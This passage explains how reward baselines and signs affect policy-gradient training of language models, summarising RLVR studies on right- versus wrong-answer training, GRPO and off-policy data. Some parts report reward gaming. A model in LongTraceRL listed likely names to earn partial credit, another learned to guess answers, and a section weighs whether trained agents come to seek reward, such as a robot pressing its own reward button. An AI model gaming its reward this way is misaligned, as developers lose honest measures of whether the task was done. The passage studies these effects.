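An agent can also get stuck when its totals are exactly zero. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in simulated auctions for advertising space. Each episode had five auctions against an opponent that always bid 5. The agent paid its own bid whenever it won and received the value of its wins at the end of the episode. The highest possible total was 25, which implies that each win was worth about 10.

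The agents started with bids of around 10, where they won but made almost no profit. Lower bids earned more, until they fell below 5 and the agent won nothing. An agent that lost all five auctions paid and received nothing, so its total was 0. Without a baseline, the REINFORCE update multiplies by that 0, so the policy doesn't change. If an update pushes the bids too low, the agent may rarely win again, and only a win could bring the bids back up.

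In the basic version, none of the REINFORCE agents kept earning high rewards, with or without a learned baseline. At the lowest of three learning rates, all of them improved briefly and then collapsed. Limiting the size of each update prevented the collapse in every REINFORCE run Kumar and colleagues tried, with or without a baseline. But a baseline made learning much steadier in another version, in which the network's outputs changed more smoothly.

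A positive baseline turns a total of 0 into a penalty. This helps while the agent still wins occasionally, because profitable bids earn totals above the baseline and losing bids earn totals below it. But once every episode has a total of 0, subtracting a constant gives every bid the same penalty. The updates then average to zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias, and the policy moves at random instead of towards higher bids. Making all the totals negative would have the same limitation.

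Kumar and colleagues didn't compare positive and negative versions of the task, and each setting had only three runs. Some of the agents' failures also had a different cause. Agents that relied on learned value estimates sometimes collapsed even with smaller updates. Just before one such collapse, the agent's estimated value for bidding slightly above 5 was about 5 lower than for bidding slightly below it, when the true value was about 5 higher.

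### Early commitment without a sign effect

Early commitment alone doesn't show that positive rewards caused it. In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) simulated a bricklayer's 49-year career, in which hard work paid more at first but gradually damaged the knees. In one version, the agent controlled only how hard it worked. Within the first 1% of training, eight of ten agents chose maximum effort at the start of the career, and reduced it only later as damage built up. They finished with a preservation score of 0.52, where 1 means no damage. The best plan that Maass and Janzen calculated kept effort low from the start and finished at 0.79.

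This looks like committal behaviour, but the explanation is different. Maass and Janzen analyse a simplified task in which the agent chooses between high and low effort, initially with equal probability. The average first update is

1/4 × (return after high effort − return after low effort).

Adding the same constant to both returns doesn't change the difference between them, so their sign doesn't matter. High effort has the higher return if its immediate advantage is greater than the reward later lost to the damage. That loss depends on what the agent does for the rest of its career, and an untrained agent hasn't yet learned to benefit from healthy knees. Even with perfectly accurate averages, it would therefore start by moving towards high effort.

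Maass and Janzen's experiments fit this account reasonably well. Agents that started with maximum effort reached almost the same final score whether they trained on careers of 13, 20, 30 or 49 years. When the researchers made the agents begin with low effort, four of ten avoided the usual pattern, compared with two of ten before. A difference of two agents is weak evidence, since it could easily be chance. In a second simulation, of a basketball player's career, only four of ten agents settled on the same kind of plan.

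They didn't test whether shifting the rewards would help. A baseline could still affect how much individual agents vary around the average update, and the two agents that escaped suggest this variation matters. To change the average update, the agent would need better information about the later costs or a better policy for the later years.

### Reward as reinforcement and reward as a goal

The policy-gradient update has also prompted a debate in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers argue that reward need not become a trained agent's goal. In policy-gradient training, reward determines how strongly the update reinforces the computations behind a choice. The agent may never observe or represent the reward.

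Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a cleaning robot puts rubbish in a bin. The resulting updates strengthen whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it could press the button itself, but it may have no motive to, because nothing in its training has strengthened thoughts about the button. Proofs that an agent will learn to maximise reward usually assume that it tries every action many times, and a robot that has never pressed the button doesn't meet that condition.

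The main reply is that training still favours policies that earn more reward. If an agent understands its situation well, doing whatever it expects to bring reward will earn at least as much as doing the task, and more whenever the two differ. Over time, the updates should therefore strengthen reward-seeking. Limited exploration prevents this only if reward and the intended task match almost perfectly during training.

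Both sides accept that the updates reinforce what came before the reward. They disagree about what a capable agent will have learned after many updates. The answer probably depends on how often training includes cases where seeking reward and doing the task lead to different actions. The proofs about baselines can't settle this, because the agents in them have only a list of scores and no understanding of why a reward arrives.

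Committal updates result from multiplying each update by R − b, whether or not the agent has any idea of reward. Loops and early endings depend more on whether the agent has learned to seek reward. If a policy-gradient agent has learned only to do its task, a penalty on every step gives it no motive to look for new ways to end the episode, although training will strengthen quitting if the agent happens to try it and loses less that way. If the agent has learned to predict reward and seek it, the same penalty gives it a reason to use any exit it knows about, including one it has never tried.

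The argument doesn't cover agents that choose actions by comparing the reward they predict for each, such as Q-learning agents or the robots that Knox and Stone's volunteers trained. These agents can favour a loop that yields positive reward, or a way to end the episode with little penalty, as soon as their estimates include it.

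## Right and wrong answers as rewards in language-model training

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one token according to those probabilities. In reinforcement-learning terms, the model is the policy, each token is an action and a complete answer is an episode.

If a question has a definite answer, as most maths problems do, a program can check the model's final result and score it. Developers call this score a verifiable reward. It is given only at the end and applies equally to every token in the answer, so if a sound argument ends in a slip that makes the result wrong, the correct steps get the same reward as the mistake.

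Checkers usually score right and wrong answers as 1 and 0 or as +1 and −1. Without a baseline, a wrong answer with a score of 0 leaves the model as it was, and one with a score of −1 becomes less likely. Apart from the step size, scores of +1 and −1 have the same effect as scores of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0.5, and other scoring schemes correspond to other baselines:

| Score for a right / wrong answer | Equivalent baseline for scores of 1 and 0 | Answers that change the model |
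|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 | right ones only |
| +1 / −1 | 0.5 | both, equally |
| +0.1 / −1 | 0.91 | both, but wrong ones ten times as strongly |
| 0 / −1 | 1 | wrong ones only |

### Training on right or wrong answers alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared training on right answers only, wrong answers only and a weighted mix of the two. The third row of the table shows the mix, which *AGPO* (2026) restates. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with about 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, drawing eight answers to each problem at a time.

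They measured the results with pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 indicates how many problems the model can still solve, even if only rarely. For comparison, they used the standard training methods PPO, which learns value estimates to use as a baseline, and GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question.

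| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted mix | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
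| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Every kind of training raised accuracy on a single try. But the model that learned only from right answers could no longer solve some problems that the base model could solve with enough tries. On MATH it was already behind at four tries, solving 81.6% of problems while the base model solved 83.7%. The model that learned only from wrong answers had almost the same single-try accuracy as the other trained models and did not fall behind the base model at 256 tries.

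The MATH figures are the strongest evidence. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the weighted mix's lead over the base model, 56.7% to 46.7%, is a difference of three problems (17 to 14).

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached with the mode on, and GRPO did about as well. Training on right answers made the model worse.

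One kind of training raises the probability of a right answer, and the other lowers the probability of a wrong one. These probabilities add up to 1, so both kinds would change the model in exactly the same way if a trainer could average over every possible answer, as with any change of baseline. The surprisingly large difference between them must therefore come from the small number of answers in each update or from details of the training program.

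Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. If we treat these as three options with a softmax policy and a step size of 0.1, A's lead over B changes as follows:

| Scores | After drawing A | After drawing B | After a wrong answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | +0.07 | −0.13 | 0 | +0.015 |
| 0 / −1 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.015 |

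With scores of 1 and 0, drawing A strengthens A and weakens B, even though B is also right. B recovers only if the model draws it. A real model can reach a right answer in many ways but draws only eight answers at a time, so most of those ways lose a little probability at every update, and a rare one may not be drawn again. These updates are committal, like those of an agent whose totals are all positive.

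With rewards of 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a wrong answer raises the probability of both methods. A still gains more, because the update raises the logits of the other options in proportion to their probabilities, but B can gain without being sampled.

Zhu and colleagues add that training on wrong answers makes only small updates for tokens the model is almost certain of, so the model can learn from a mistake without forgetting the ordinary grammar around it. They also say the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Their entropy measurements fit this account. Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly, fell quickly in training on right answers and stayed near its original level in training on wrong ones. PPO and GRPO were in between.

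### Diversity and length in later experiments

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (December 2025), Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models. Training on right answers again reduced entropy, and training on wrong answers again preserved it. Responses also grew progressively shorter with training on right answers alone, and longer with training on wrong answers alone.

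They were much less positive about using wrong answers alone. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either kind of answer by itself helped less than both together. On a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one, either kind alone did harm. Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without such training, did not improve steadily with wrong answers alone and eventually produced garbled characters. This risk is foreseeable because an update that only lowers the probability of mistakes shifts some of that probability to anything else the model might write, including nonsense. With right answers alone, the same model learned to guess the result without working it out.

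Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on wrong answers alone only matched the pass@32 of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both right and wrong answers. Tang and colleagues conclude that Zhu and colleagues' finding holds only for certain models. When they varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best on problems outside the training set.

In May 2026, Zeng, Li and colleagues (*EAPO*) made the same comparison on open-ended medical questions. Because these questions have no single right answer, the researchers scored each response on a scale and treated it as positive if its score was at least the average for that question. Training on only the positive responses again reduced entropy and response length, and training on only the negative ones increased both.

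Which model did better depended on how quality was measured. On one of the two test sets, the positive-only model scored 0.783 for its reasoning, as graded by a language model, and the negative-only model scored 0.544. The negative-only model scored higher on overlap with the reference answer's wording, at 0.194 against 0.147.

Zeng and colleagues report that the best weighting counted negative responses five times as heavily as positive ones. On the other test set, it had a word-overlap score of 0.337, compared with 0.327 for negative responses alone. I wouldn't rely much on that ratio, because their two tables give 0.312 and 0.301 for GRPO on this test set, a difference about as large as the one between the two weightings. A ratio of one to twenty also scored 0.263, much worse than leaving out positive responses, which is hard to explain except as instability in training.

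All three groups' weights made right answers count less than wrong ones, but by different amounts. The best weight for right answers relative to wrong ones was 0.5 for Tang and colleagues and 0.2 for Zeng and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues used 0.1.

### Why likely answers gain more

Two propositions in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, by Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), describe which right answers benefit from training. Right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, and a KL penalty of strength β lowers the reward as the model moves away from the base model. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

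According to the first proposition, training is more likely to raise the probability of a right answer the more probable that answer is under the base model. Training can reward a right answer only if the base model has produced it, and common answers appear more often. In a sample of eight, method A has a 98% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 57% for method B.

The second proposition concerns a trainer who knows every right answer. Each one then gains probability in proportion to what it had before. If e^(1/β) is 9, the percentages for our example are:

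| | Method A | Method B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Trainer knows that A and B are right | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| Trainer has seen A but not B | 86 | 2 | 12 |

The second proposition describes a mild effect, because A remains exactly four times as likely as B even though A gains 32 percentage points and B only 8. The model loses variety among its right answers only in the last row, where B falls from 10% to 2% because it never appeared in the sample.

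Adding a constant to every score would multiply every answer's weight by the same factor, so the resulting probabilities would not change. But the score given to unsampled answers does matter. Gai and colleagues give them 0, the same as wrong answers. If the trainer instead gave sampled wrong answers −1 and all other answers 0, the result would be 72%, 18% and 10% even if B had never been sampled. Zero starting values help a Q-learning agent with step penalties in the same way. The drawback is that unsampled wrong answers also gain probability.

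GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the arbitrary zero by setting a baseline for each question. The program draws a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right one counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. If six are right, the values are +0.58 and −1.73. These values are the same whether the checker uses 1 and 0 or +1 and −1. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model doesn't change.

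Wrong answers therefore always become less likely if the group also contains right ones, and a positive score alone is not enough to strengthen an answer. But A and B are both right, so they get the same number even though A is more common. The baseline also leaves the direction of the average update for each question unchanged, so A's lead over B still grows for as long as the model makes mistakes. B gets no direct support from a group in which it doesn't appear.

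Gai and colleagues compared a GRPO-trained model with its base model at very large numbers of tries. The GRPO model was 9.5 points ahead at one try and 0.7 ahead at 2,048, but 3.8 behind at 8,192. They then changed GRPO to give unlikely right answers a larger bonus and unlikely wrong answers a larger penalty. The resulting model stayed ahead of the base model throughout, and led by 1.6 points at 8,192 tries.

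Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, take the opposite approach to wrong answers, grouping past mistakes by type and penalising the common types more. Their method also outperformed those they compared it with, raising average pass@1 by up to 4.1 points and pass@128 by up to 4.4. The two remedies may be more compatible than they look, since the first depends on how likely the exact text was and the second on how often the model has made that type of mistake.

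Their results also suggest that GRPO doesn't always make a model lose its rarer solutions. GRPO raised average pass@128 across five maths tests from 75.7% to 81.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 75.6% to 78.0% on Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 75.4% to 74.2% on Qwen3-1.7B. Training can still raise pass@128 on problems that the base model rarely solves within 128 tries, so where the base and trained models' pass@k curves cross depends on the model, the problems and how answers are sampled.

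Counting different wordings can also hide a loss of variety in methods. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, used GRPO to train a model to propose improvements to software such as recommender systems. The model kept proposing the same few kinds of method. Measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while those of variety in methods changed by 18% to 29%.

A more accurate reward made the model favour one kind of method even more. The reward came from a second model that predicted how useful each idea would be. As the second model's accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the most common kind of method rose from 49.1% of proposals to 58.8% and then 62.5%. Some of this may be correct behaviour under the reward. If one kind of method scores highest on average, a model that maximises the score should favour it, and a more accurate reward makes that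 easier to learn.

### Adding right answers the model rarely finds

If rare solutions don't appear in the sample, a trainer can try to supply them. Kim and Barke tested this in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 500 problems so hard that it got only about 2% of its answers right. In two of three conditions, a parallel model saw part of the solution as a hint and wrote answers for the training set.

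Such answers distort the update because the hint changes how often the model writes them. This effectively multiplies each answer's reward by its probability with the hint divided by its probability without it. Kim and Barke give the example of two right answers with normal probabilities of 1% and 4%, which a hint changes to 10% and 2%. Their rewards of 1 then act like rewards of 10 and 0.5. One condition left this distortion in, and another corrected it.

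For roughly the first 250 of 500 updates, the model without hints outperformed the two models with hints on 300 new problems. Both then overtook it. By the end, its pass@k was lower than before training, while theirs was higher. Kim and Barke attribute this to the unhinted model having few successes, all from a handful of problems, and training kept reinforcing those successes.

The evidence is stronger for variety than for accuracy. With the distortion corrected, the gain in pass@k over the unhinted model was statistically significant, but the gain in pass@1 could have been chance (95% interval from −0.2 to +1.1 points). All three conditions used GRPO, so its baseline alone didn't prevent the narrowing. The comparison between corrected and unhinted training is particularly informative because the two were designed to make the same average update and differed mainly in which right answers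 they sampled.

### When the answers come from an older policy

The evidence so far favours giving wrong answers at least as much weight as right ones. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, however, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) recommend giving wrong answers less weight. They study training on answers from a different policy, usually an older version of the same model. Developers often do this because writing and checking answers can take minutes or hours, so using them for only one update is wasteful.

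In this setting, the baseline changes the average update. Let μ(a) be the older policy's probability of answer a, π(a) the current policy's, m the older policy's average reward, and b the baseline. For a softmax policy, the score of a changes on average by

α × [μ(a) × (r(a) − b) − π(a) × (m − b)].

The baseline b cancels if the two policies are the same. Otherwise it remains, multiplied by π(a) − μ(a), so a higher baseline pushes the model away from what the older policy did, and a lower one pulls it back.

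When b is below m, the last term restrains an answer more as it becomes likelier, and training settles on a mixture. At b = m this restraint disappears, and one answer usually takes all the probability. Above m, the term changes sign and adds to the lead of whatever is already likely. With an older policy that uses method A 40% of the time, method B 10% of the time and is otherwise wrong, m is 0.5, and training ends here:

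| Baseline | Method A | Method B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Arnal and colleagues prove that if the baseline b is below m, each round of such training gives a policy at least as good as the one that supplied the answers. If each new policy then supplies the answers for the next round, the process reaches the best possible reward only if the baseline is low enough. A baseline far below m is safe but slow. With a baseline at or above m, a round can lower the average reward, and later rounds cannot choose the options it eliminates. The researchers also tested the method on simple choice tasks and on Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models, and concluded that a conservatively low baseline is right for older data.

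Both recommendations try to stop the model from narrowing too early. They differ mainly because of what happens after the model has corrected a mistake. Suppose training has brought our example to 79% A, 20% B and 1% wrong. If the model trains on its own answers, only 1% of them are wrong, compared with half if it still trains on the older policy's answers. Each wrong answer widens A's lead over B a little, so the lead grows 50 times as fast with the older policy's answers, even though the model now rarely makes those mistakes.

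Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, describe the effect of a lower baseline as pessimism, meaning caution about answers that the old data doesn't cover. A model that writes its own training answers can safely be optimistic about untried ones, because they will soon be tested. When a model trains on old data, an answer that gains probability only because others failed may go unchecked for a long time. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) similarly interprets the lower baseline as an extra reward for imitating the older policy.

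Training can be more or less on-policy. Zhu and colleagues drew answers to 1,024 problems at a time and divided them into smaller batches for the updates, so later updates in each round used answers from a slightly older policy. Most training programs also limit the size of each update or weight old answers by how likely the current model is to write them, but the formula above does neither. Arnal and colleagues' warning applies most clearly when the data is old and the program makes many updates before replacing it, with no such correction.

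Right and wrong answers can have unequal effects even when their scores add up to zero. *ASymPO* (2026) describes this problem in training where one group of machines writes answers while another updates the model, and the program has no record of the probabilities the older policy gave those answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* corrects for old data differently depending on whether an answer is right or wrong.

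A later test gives Arnal and colleagues' method only moderate support. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that, when trained on stale answers, the method averaged 48.4% over seven maths tests, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on four tests, including MATH500 by 9 points, but lower on the three sets of competition problems, AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. All the scores are pass@1, so they don't show which method preserves more variety. The base model matters too. Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighting for models that are already strong, and Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers alone can ruin a model, even when the answers are fresh.

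### Rewards that strengthen the wrong thing

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that rewards assigned at random raised some Qwen models' maths scores. The models more often used methods they already had, such as writing out code to solve a problem. Other model families gained little or nothing.

Random rewards give the policy-gradient update no direction on average, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. Shao and colleagues attribute the accuracy gains from random rewards to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. If the limit is 20% either way, a token with a probability of 10% can rise to about 12% or fall to about 8%. A token at 90% can fall to about 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, so clipping never stops it from rising. Common tokens can therefore rise freely, which strengthens the habits they belong to. Accuracy improves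 if those habits tend to produce correct answers.

Wu and colleagues challenged this result in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), arguing that the Qwen models' training data probably included some of the test problems. They found that only accurate rewards brought steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. Clipping may still favour behaviour that is already common, but the gains in test scores are poor evidence that random rewards teach a model to reason.

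Answer length can also distort the reward. GRPO's original formula divides each answer's update by its number of tokens. Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that this reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter ones when they are right. Liu and colleagues recommend removing this division.

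The division may also help to explain why training on right answers shortened responses and training on wrong ones lengthened them. When each update is divided by length, adding a constant c to every score no longer leaves the average update unchanged. It adds

c × ∇(average of 1/length),

which favours short answers if c is positive and long ones if it is negative. Going from scores of 1 and 0 to scores of 0 and −1 subtracts 1 from every score, and so favours longer answers. Zhu and colleagues' formula includes this division. But the formula Tang and colleagues give for their own method does not, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They suggest that right answers teach the model the most direct route to a solution, while wrong answers put no value on being brief.

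Giving partial credit for wrong answers is a more deliberate change. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from very long collections of documents. Each question required a chain of eight facts. In addition to rewarding right answers, they gave credit, with a weight of 0.3, for mentioning the people, places and things along the chain. One version gave this credit only to right answers, while the other gave it to wrong answers too.

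Qwen3-4B averaged 59.0 over five tests when only right answers could earn the credit, 57.1 when wrong answers could earn it too, and 53.3 before training. Giving wrong answers credit led to fewer right answers during training and fewer of the relevant names, but a higher combined reward. Lin and colleagues think the model learned to list likely names from the documents, much as an agent can collect progress rewards without finishing its task.

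GRPO's baseline makes partial credit affect training more than its weight suggests. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, and one earns 0.30 for its names while the others earn 0.15. Without partial credit, the model wouldn't change. With partial credit, GRPO subtracts the average, divides by the very small standard deviation, and gives the best wrong answer +2.65, the same as a single right answer among seven wrong ones would get.

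The comparison covers one model, and most of the 1.9-point difference comes from two of the five tests. On LongBench v2, one of the other three, giving credit to wrong answers scored higher, at 45.5 against 44.1.
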